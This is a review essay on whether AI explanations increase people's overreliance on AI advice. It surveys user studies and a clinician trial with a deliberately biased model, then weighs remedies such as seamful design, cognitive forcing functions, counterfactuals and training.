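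*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) made checking easier still by putting the evidence in the same window as the AI's advice. Its 208 participants each looked at eight claims and chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. But people who saw reasons for the verdict checked less. Of that group, 57 per cent opened every piece of evidence, compared with 83 per cent of those who saw no explanation.

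*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) summarises this experiment and adds that people often used the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. This fits the cost account, but Warren and colleagues recruited only enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, so they may have missed a small rise in overreliance.

By contrast, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used problems that participants were unlikely to be able to check. High-school graduates judged answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and half of the answers were wrong. One group also saw the reasoning trace, which is the text DeepSeek R1 produced before answering. Another group saw an argument for the answer that a model wrote afterwards.

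Palod and colleagues conclude that both kinds of text are persuasive but not informative. This seems right for the arguments but doesn't fit their figures for the traces. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their accuracy rose from 53.8 to 60.4 per cent. Each group had only 25 people, so neither pattern is reliable.

| Explanation | Followed right advice, without → with | Followed wrong advice, without → with |
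|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a car-price verdict (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% |
| Explanation of a factual answer, no sources (Kim and colleagues) | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% |
| Reasons for a fact-checking verdict (Warren and colleagues) | 72.8% → 76.1% | 35.5% → 39.5% |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty (Warren and colleagues) | 72.8% → 71.4% | 35.5% → 32.1% |
| Reasoning trace (Palod and colleagues) | 60.4% → 75.0% | 54.2% → 54.0% |
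| Argument for the answer (Palod and colleagues) | 60.4% → 74.0% | 54.2% → 58.0% |

The starting rates are not comparable across rows. Kim and colleagues, for instance, deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why their participants agreed with wrong answers more than right ones. The changes in the rates are more informative. With explanations, people followed wrong advice more often in four of the six rows, but only by 2 to 5 points, and the increase for right advice was usually larger. On these figures, explanations mostly make people more likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong, and may also help them a little in telling right advice from wrong.

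Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found firmer evidence of harm. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether examples of praise for a student were effective, with advice from a model that was right 80 per cent of the time. Written reasons made people follow wrong advice more often (p = 0.004). Among the tutors, the rate rose from 66 per cent with the verdict alone to 75 per cent with reasons. Highlighting the relevant words had no such effect. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy, but both increased the time per item from about 6 or 7 seconds to between 10 and 13.

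The 75 per cent figure overstates the AI's influence, because people can agree with wrong advice on items they would have got wrong anyway. Working without AI, Chen and colleagues' participants chose wrongly on more than half of the items where the AI would have erred.

### Do people read the explanations?

Asking people for an answer before they see the advice avoids that problem. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, then showed them an AI's suggestion and let them change their answer. Accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent across the 283 people whose data they analysed. These figures combine people who saw explanations with people who didn't, so they are evidence that the advice helped but provide little evidence about the effect of the explanations.

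The researchers had also hidden an instruction inside one explanation, telling readers to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who received it, 87 per cent missed it. People gave their final answer in less than five seconds in 44.8 per cent of all cases.

The hidden instruction came with the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so participants had little to gain from reading further. In general, they spent only about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their own answer as when it didn't, as the cost account would predict. But when a person and an AI make the same mistake, the person has the least reason to read the explanation that might reveal it.

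Readers can miss what an explanation leaves out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a model's step-by-step reasoning about a moral situation, often with a planted flaw. Participants reported an error in 69 per cent of the explanations with a contradiction and 66 per cent of those with an invented detail, but only 39 per cent of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in about 16 per cent of the sound explanations. Confident wording made them less likely to report errors but didn't change how much they agreed with the model's verdict. Every participant saw some reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether the verdict alone would have misled fewer people.

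### Clinicians and a biased AI

Clinicians know far more about their subject than most of these participants, which should make explanations easier for them to check. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Each clinician first diagnosed two patients alone and later had an AI's help with six. For three of those six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

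Clinicians working alone were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline, in percentage points.

| | AI without heatmaps | AI with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, so the advice caused the fall and the heatmaps did not prevent it. If anything, clinicians with heatmaps did slightly better, by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the heatmaps did harm, and they may have helped modestly.

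The heatmaps contained the clue that clinicians needed. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features outside the lungs, such as bone density, and some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Jabbour explains that clinicians have to understand both what a heatmap is and what that particular heatmap means.

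Other medical studies suggest that explanations add little to the effect of the advice itself. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. The AI's suggestions changed their prescriptions, but adding a feature-importance explanation did not increase that influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy in reading brain scans rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with an AI's predictions. When heatmaps were added, accuracy was 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain. The reviewers judged only eight of the studies they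 covered, 15.7 per cent, to be at low risk of bias.

Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations didn't improve it further. They also cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Explanations could still be harmful even if their average effect is near zero. If an AI is right half the time and an explanation makes people agree with it 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy stays the same even though they accept more of its errors.

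### Deployed systems

In all these experiments, researchers selected the cases, and in most they also prepared the advice in advance. The closest to normal use is a smaller study that Kim and colleagues ran before their main experiment. In June 2024, they watched 16 people answer questions with the live version of ChatGPT, which explained its answers by default. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer 33 out of 34 times when it was right and 9 out of 13 times when it was wrong.

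This is overreliance on a real product, but nobody used a version of ChatGPT without explanations, so the explanations may not have contributed to it. To find out, a company would have to withhold explanations from randomly chosen users and then establish which of the AI's answers were wrong. Companies can easily withhold explanations, but identifying the wrong answers is hard because people mostly ask an AI questions that have no recorded answer to check against.

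### Are these results pitfalls?

The clinician trial didn't find a pitfall in Ehsan and Riedl's sense, because the heatmaps did no detectable harm. But a pitfall could still arise in how hospitals use explanations. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic transparent so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan. A hospital that relies on its doctors to spot bias this way may neglect other safeguards, though the trial did not examine this.

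The written reasons in Chen and colleagues' experiment come closer to being an explainability pitfall. The researchers had hoped the reasons would help, but they led people to follow more wrong advice. Whether this effect was unanticipated is debatable, because Bansal and colleagues had reported a similar one four years earlier.

The best example of an explainability pitfall is probably the pair of agreeing verdicts in the used-car experiment. Mishra and colleagues had predicted that separate verdicts would help people judge the advice, but people caught fewer errors where the verdicts agreed. The two verdicts also appeared to explain the overall verdict better than they did. They were not steps towards it, because the researchers had obtained it with a separate query to the model.

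Whether that effect is negative depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In 1,000 decisions on such listings, showing the two verdicts would lead people to accept about 69 more correct pieces of advice and about 31 more wrong ones. Someone would make more correct decisions but still be worse off if accepting a wrong verdict harmed her more than about twice as much as rejecting a correct one.

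## The proposed remedies and how well they have been tested

In the 2024 version of their argument, Ehsan and Riedl propose ways to find and avoid explainability pitfalls at three levels: research on users, the design of explanations, and the organisations that build AI systems. They don't expect anyone to eliminate the pitfalls, and they offer the proposals as a first step without testing them. The relevant experiments come from other work and mostly concern the design of explanations.

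### Research on varied users before release

Because pitfalls tend to show only in use, Ehsan and Riedl want researchers to test explanations before release with users who differ in education and occupation, as the two groups in the robot study did. They also want several rounds of testing, using the results of each round to revise the design.

This takes many participants if the research is to detect effects of the size that experiments have found. Suppose people follow wrong advice 50 per cent of the time without an explanation and 55 per cent of the time with one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise at the usual significance level, a researcher needs about 1,560 decisions on wrong advice from people who see the explanation and as many from people who don't. If each person judges four cases with wrong advice, that means nearly 800 people, and more in practice because one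 person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Testing whether the effect differs between two kinds of user would take several times as many people.

Pitfalls do little damage in a laboratory study, but most such studies last an hour or less, and users' behavior can change over longer periods. Someone who reads the first ten explanations carefully may ignore later ones. Ehsan and Riedl list how pitfalls develop over time as an open question.

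### Seamful design

At the design level, Ehsan and Riedl draw on Langer's photocopier experiment to argue that explanations should demand some effort, so that users reflect on them instead of just accepting them. Their main proposal is seamful design. A seam is a mismatch between what an AI system's designers assumed and the conditions in which people use it. Most designers try to hide seams, but a seamful design shows the ones that would help the user. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) compares this to a map of the Wi-Fi signal in a house, which lets people avoid sitting in the dead zones.

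*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a loan officer, Nadia, whose software rejects Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers. The software lists the features behind its decision, and none of them looks wrong to her. But its developers last updated it in 2020, when applicants could have no more than three active loans. The rules have allowed five since 2021, and Ahmed has four. If Nadia knows about the mismatch, she can ask for a manual review. A feature-level explanation could be perfectly faithful and still not help her, because the model did apply the old limit.

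The design process has three steps:

1. **Imagine breakdowns.** The team asks what could go wrong, for instance that loan officers come to rely on the software too much.
2. **Look for the seams behind them.** Team members pretend that they want to cause the breakdown and ask how they would do it. They go through six stages of the system's life, from data collection to maintenance, and write down each seam as a gap between what they expected and what could really happen.
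3. **Choose which seams to show.** A seam earns a place on the user's screen if it helps her act on the AI's advice, contest it, or adapt it to her own purposes.

Ehsan and colleagues tried this process with 43 people, including data scientists, designers, researchers and five loan officers, in sessions that averaged 65 minutes. For Nadia's case, the participants identified 85 seams and chose to show 47. Everyone found at least one seam and could apply the idea to a project from their own field. One participant described an airline pricing model built on data from before the Covid-19 pandemic. Travel agents might have trusted the model less blindly if they had known how old the data was.

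The study tested whether people could find and use seams when given a good deal of help. The researchers first walked each participant through an example and supplied sample breakdowns. They had picked the participants from 258 applicants, favouring those who described their work in detail. The study didn't compare real or simulated loan decisions made with and without the seams on screen, so it can't establish whether seeing the seams would lead users to rely on the AI more appropriately. Ehsan and colleagues call the findings "formative rather than evaluative".

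Nadia's case also makes the method look easier than it would usually be. Somebody at the bank must have noticed the outdated limit to warn her about it, and that person could try to have it corrected. Ehsan and colleagues reasonably reply that some mismatches can't be fixed quickly, for example when regulation delays a model update. But many seams are vaguer than the outdated limit. If Nadia were warned that the training data may be skewed, she still wouldn't know whether to doubt the decision in front of her. One participant asked for figures on how many decisions each seam affects, which would help.

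Teams could abuse the choice of which seams to show. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that teams with too many seams could rank them by how well they fit business goals, but a bank that did so might hide the most embarrassing ones. Chromik and colleagues would count this as a dark pattern. Several participants in Ehsan and colleagues' study foresaw the problem, and one asked who would win when a product team's launch plans conflicted with the AI ethics team's views.

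### Cognitive forcing functions

A more direct remedy is a cognitive forcing function, an interface step, such as a delay or a required first answer, that makes users think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation straight away. Others had to click a button to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

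When the AI chose the wrong ingredient to remove, people with the forcing steps followed it 48 per cent of the time, down from 64 per cent (p = 0.003). For the complete decision, including the replacement, the rate fell from 30 to 26 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another.

| Correct answers | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
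|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Complete decision, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Complete decision, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions. A rough calculation from adjusted averages puts the fall in accuracy on the rest at about 72 to about 67 per cent, which suggests that forcing made people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. Even with forcing, they caught far fewer of the AI's errors than people working alone would have avoided.

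Participants rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but neither difference was significant. Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. They base that claim largely on correlations. Participants who trusted or liked a system more did worse when it was wrong, but this may be because trusting people follow more advice whatever the interface.

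The benefits may also be uneven. Forcing significantly helped with complete decisions only among people who enjoy mental effort, as measured by a short questionnaire. But it helped with choosing which ingredient to remove by similar amounts whether or not people enjoy mental effort. Forcing may not work everywhere, either. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which it made people defer more to automation, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians.

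### Counterfactuals and what-if questions

Ehsan and Riedl give interactive counterfactual explanations as an example of seamful design. They wonder whether the students in the robot study would have judged the Q-values better if someone had prompted them with what-if scenarios. Nobody has run that experiment on the robots, but Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, tried counterfactuals on a clinical task. Seven therapists and ten laypeople assessed videos of stroke survivors' exercises. In both conditions, they gave their own assessment first, then saw the AI's output with the features that mattered most. One condition also included counterfactuals. The AI was right on three cases and wrong on five in each condition.

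Lee and Chew report the changes as shares of all decisions. Dividing them by the number of right or wrong outputs each group saw shows the drawbacks more clearly.

| Effect of adding counterfactuals | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 fewer out of 35 (−31 points) | 6 fewer out of 21 (−29 points) |
| Laypeople | 28 fewer out of 50 (−56 points) | 4 fewer out of 30 (−13 points) |

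With counterfactuals, the therapists' wariness of right outputs rose almost as much as their wariness of wrong ones. At these rates, counterfactuals would improve their decisions only if the AI were right less than about 52 per cent of the time, and no hospital should use an AI that inaccurate. For laypeople the threshold is about 81 per cent. Both figures are very uncertain because there were so few participants, but much of Lee and Chew's headline gain clearly came from using an AI that was wrong more often than right. Counterfactuals also added 18 seconds to the average decision. Participants rated the system less useful, less trustworthy and more frustrating when it included counterfactuals, but they split evenly when asked directly which version they preferred.

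In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of getting users to scrutinize an AI's plans. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts that an AI had produced for five writing tasks, and three of the plans contained a planted error. One group answered what-if questions about a key step failing or changing, another identified an assumption behind a step, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The what-if group accepted flawed work most often, and the assumption group did so least often (p = 0.008). Yet people interviewed separately, who tried both methods, found the what-if questions more helpful, so a company that chose between the methods by asking its users would have picked the less effective one.

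Neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions, so the trial supports forcing less than the paper's summary suggests. For the assumption questions, participants chose from possible assumptions written by a language model, which may have pointed some of them towards the flaw, while the what-if questions followed a fixed template. A regression in the paper associates the assumption questions with less accurate feedback than no questions. However, that regression also reverses the paper's raw results on which tasks were harder, so Ghosh and colleagues may have coded accuracy the wrong way round. If they did, the regression would favour the assumption questions.

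In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), counterfactual explanations that gave a range of values significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, but those that gave a single value did not. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features from participants. They treat greater reliance as a sign of trust, but more reliance is an improvement only when the advice is worth following.

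Counterfactuals can also mislead users. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. An AI had predicted that he earned less than £30,000. Some participants also read counterfactuals, for example that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. These participants recommended such changes more strongly than people who saw only the prediction (p < 0.001), although they did not rate the factors as better predictors of salary.

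Changing an AI's prediction may not change the outcome it predicts. A loan applicant can reasonably act on a counterfactual because the bank's model helps decide whether she gets the loan. But buying a plant might change an AI's prediction of Tom's salary without changing what his employer pays him. Tešić and Hahn made up the counterfactuals for their experiment and measured beliefs through participants' recommendations, so their results don't show how often real systems mislead people in this way.

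### Warnings and training

In a second experiment, with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn added a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that the factors might not cause higher salaries. People who read it recommended the changes less strongly (p = 0.01), about as strongly as people who had seen no counterfactuals. This is encouraging for such a simple remedy. But participants saw the note again just before they answered, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A warning that people see every day may also lose its effect.

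Ehsan and Riedl want organisations to go further and run "pitfall literacy" programmes. Designers would work through cases like the robot study and imagine what could go wrong with their own products, while users would learn to recognise when an explanation is misleading them. They cite work on teaching people about dark patterns as a precedent, but dark patterns are easier to teach because each is a deliberate trick that a teacher can point out. A course on pitfalls can cover only those that researchers have already found, unless it teaches a general suspicion of explanations, which could lead people to reject good advice.

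Ehsan and Riedl report no trial of pitfall training and leave open how to assess it. The experiments on forcing steps and counterfactuals did not test it either. The closest work concerns learning about a particular AI. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) propose introducing health professionals to a system by showing them the training cases most similar to the one they are assessing. *Show Me How* (2025) found that users who knew about language models' flaws were more cautious with a chatbot, so it recommends tutorials and in-app warnings for novices. That study did not measure overreliance directly, and people who already know about AI may be more cautious for other reasons.

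Training alone may not be enough. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which forcing steps at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases beforehand. Doctors who make diagnostic errors often have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it.

### Organisations and their incentives

Ehsan and Riedl also want companies to design explanations together with users, who may notice problems that developers miss. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) similarly argue that better explanations alone will never be enough. They propose borrowing habits from organisations that have to be unusually reliable, such as having each member of a medical team review an AI's diagnosis alone before they discuss it. They also suggest asking people to explain themselves whenever they disregard the AI. This could backfire, because agreeing with the AI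 would then take less work than disagreeing. The paper reports no trial of either proposal.

The hardest organisational problem is that a company may profit from uncritical users. According to Ehsan and Riedl, developers commonly assume that people adopt a tool because they trust it, and trust it because they accept what it tells them. This assumption ignores whether the AI deserves trust. Nobody would trust a colleague who demanded agreement with everything he said. Ehsan and Riedl think trust in AI could instead be based on informed scepticism and on knowing what a system can't do.

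They admit that market pressure works against this, so they appeal to self-interest by suggesting that managers imagine the worst possible headline about their product and estimate what a scandal or lawsuit would cost. That might work for a pitfall that causes a visible disaster, but it gives a company little reason to fix one that nobody notices.

### Can reflection and acceptance coexist?

One objection is that people use AI to save effort, so a tool that demands more of it is less useful to them. A clinician who had to wait 30 seconds on each of 60 cases a day would lose half an hour. Ehsan and Riedl reply that people can reflect on advice and still accept it, which is true but doesn't address the extra effort. Lee and Chew's participants found the version with counterfactuals more laborious, but Buçinca and colleagues' participants did not rate the task as more difficult with forcing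 steps, so the burden depends on the design.

One way to reduce the effort of checking an AI's advice is to make its mistakes easier to see. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people followed wrong advice less often when the explanation made the AI's error more obvious. But designers usually can't highlight errors they don't know about.

Another remedy is to ask for reflection only when users seem too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports experiments in which the AI presented arguments against its own advice only when a user's trust was high, with a threshold of 8 out of 10. This reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in almost all the settings tested. When trust was low, showing arguments for the advice reduced underreliance. These results are the best support for Ehsan and Riedl's reply, because users had extra reading only some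 of the time and made better decisions. A commercial product would still need a way to know how much each user trusts it, and people may not tolerate being asked before every decision.
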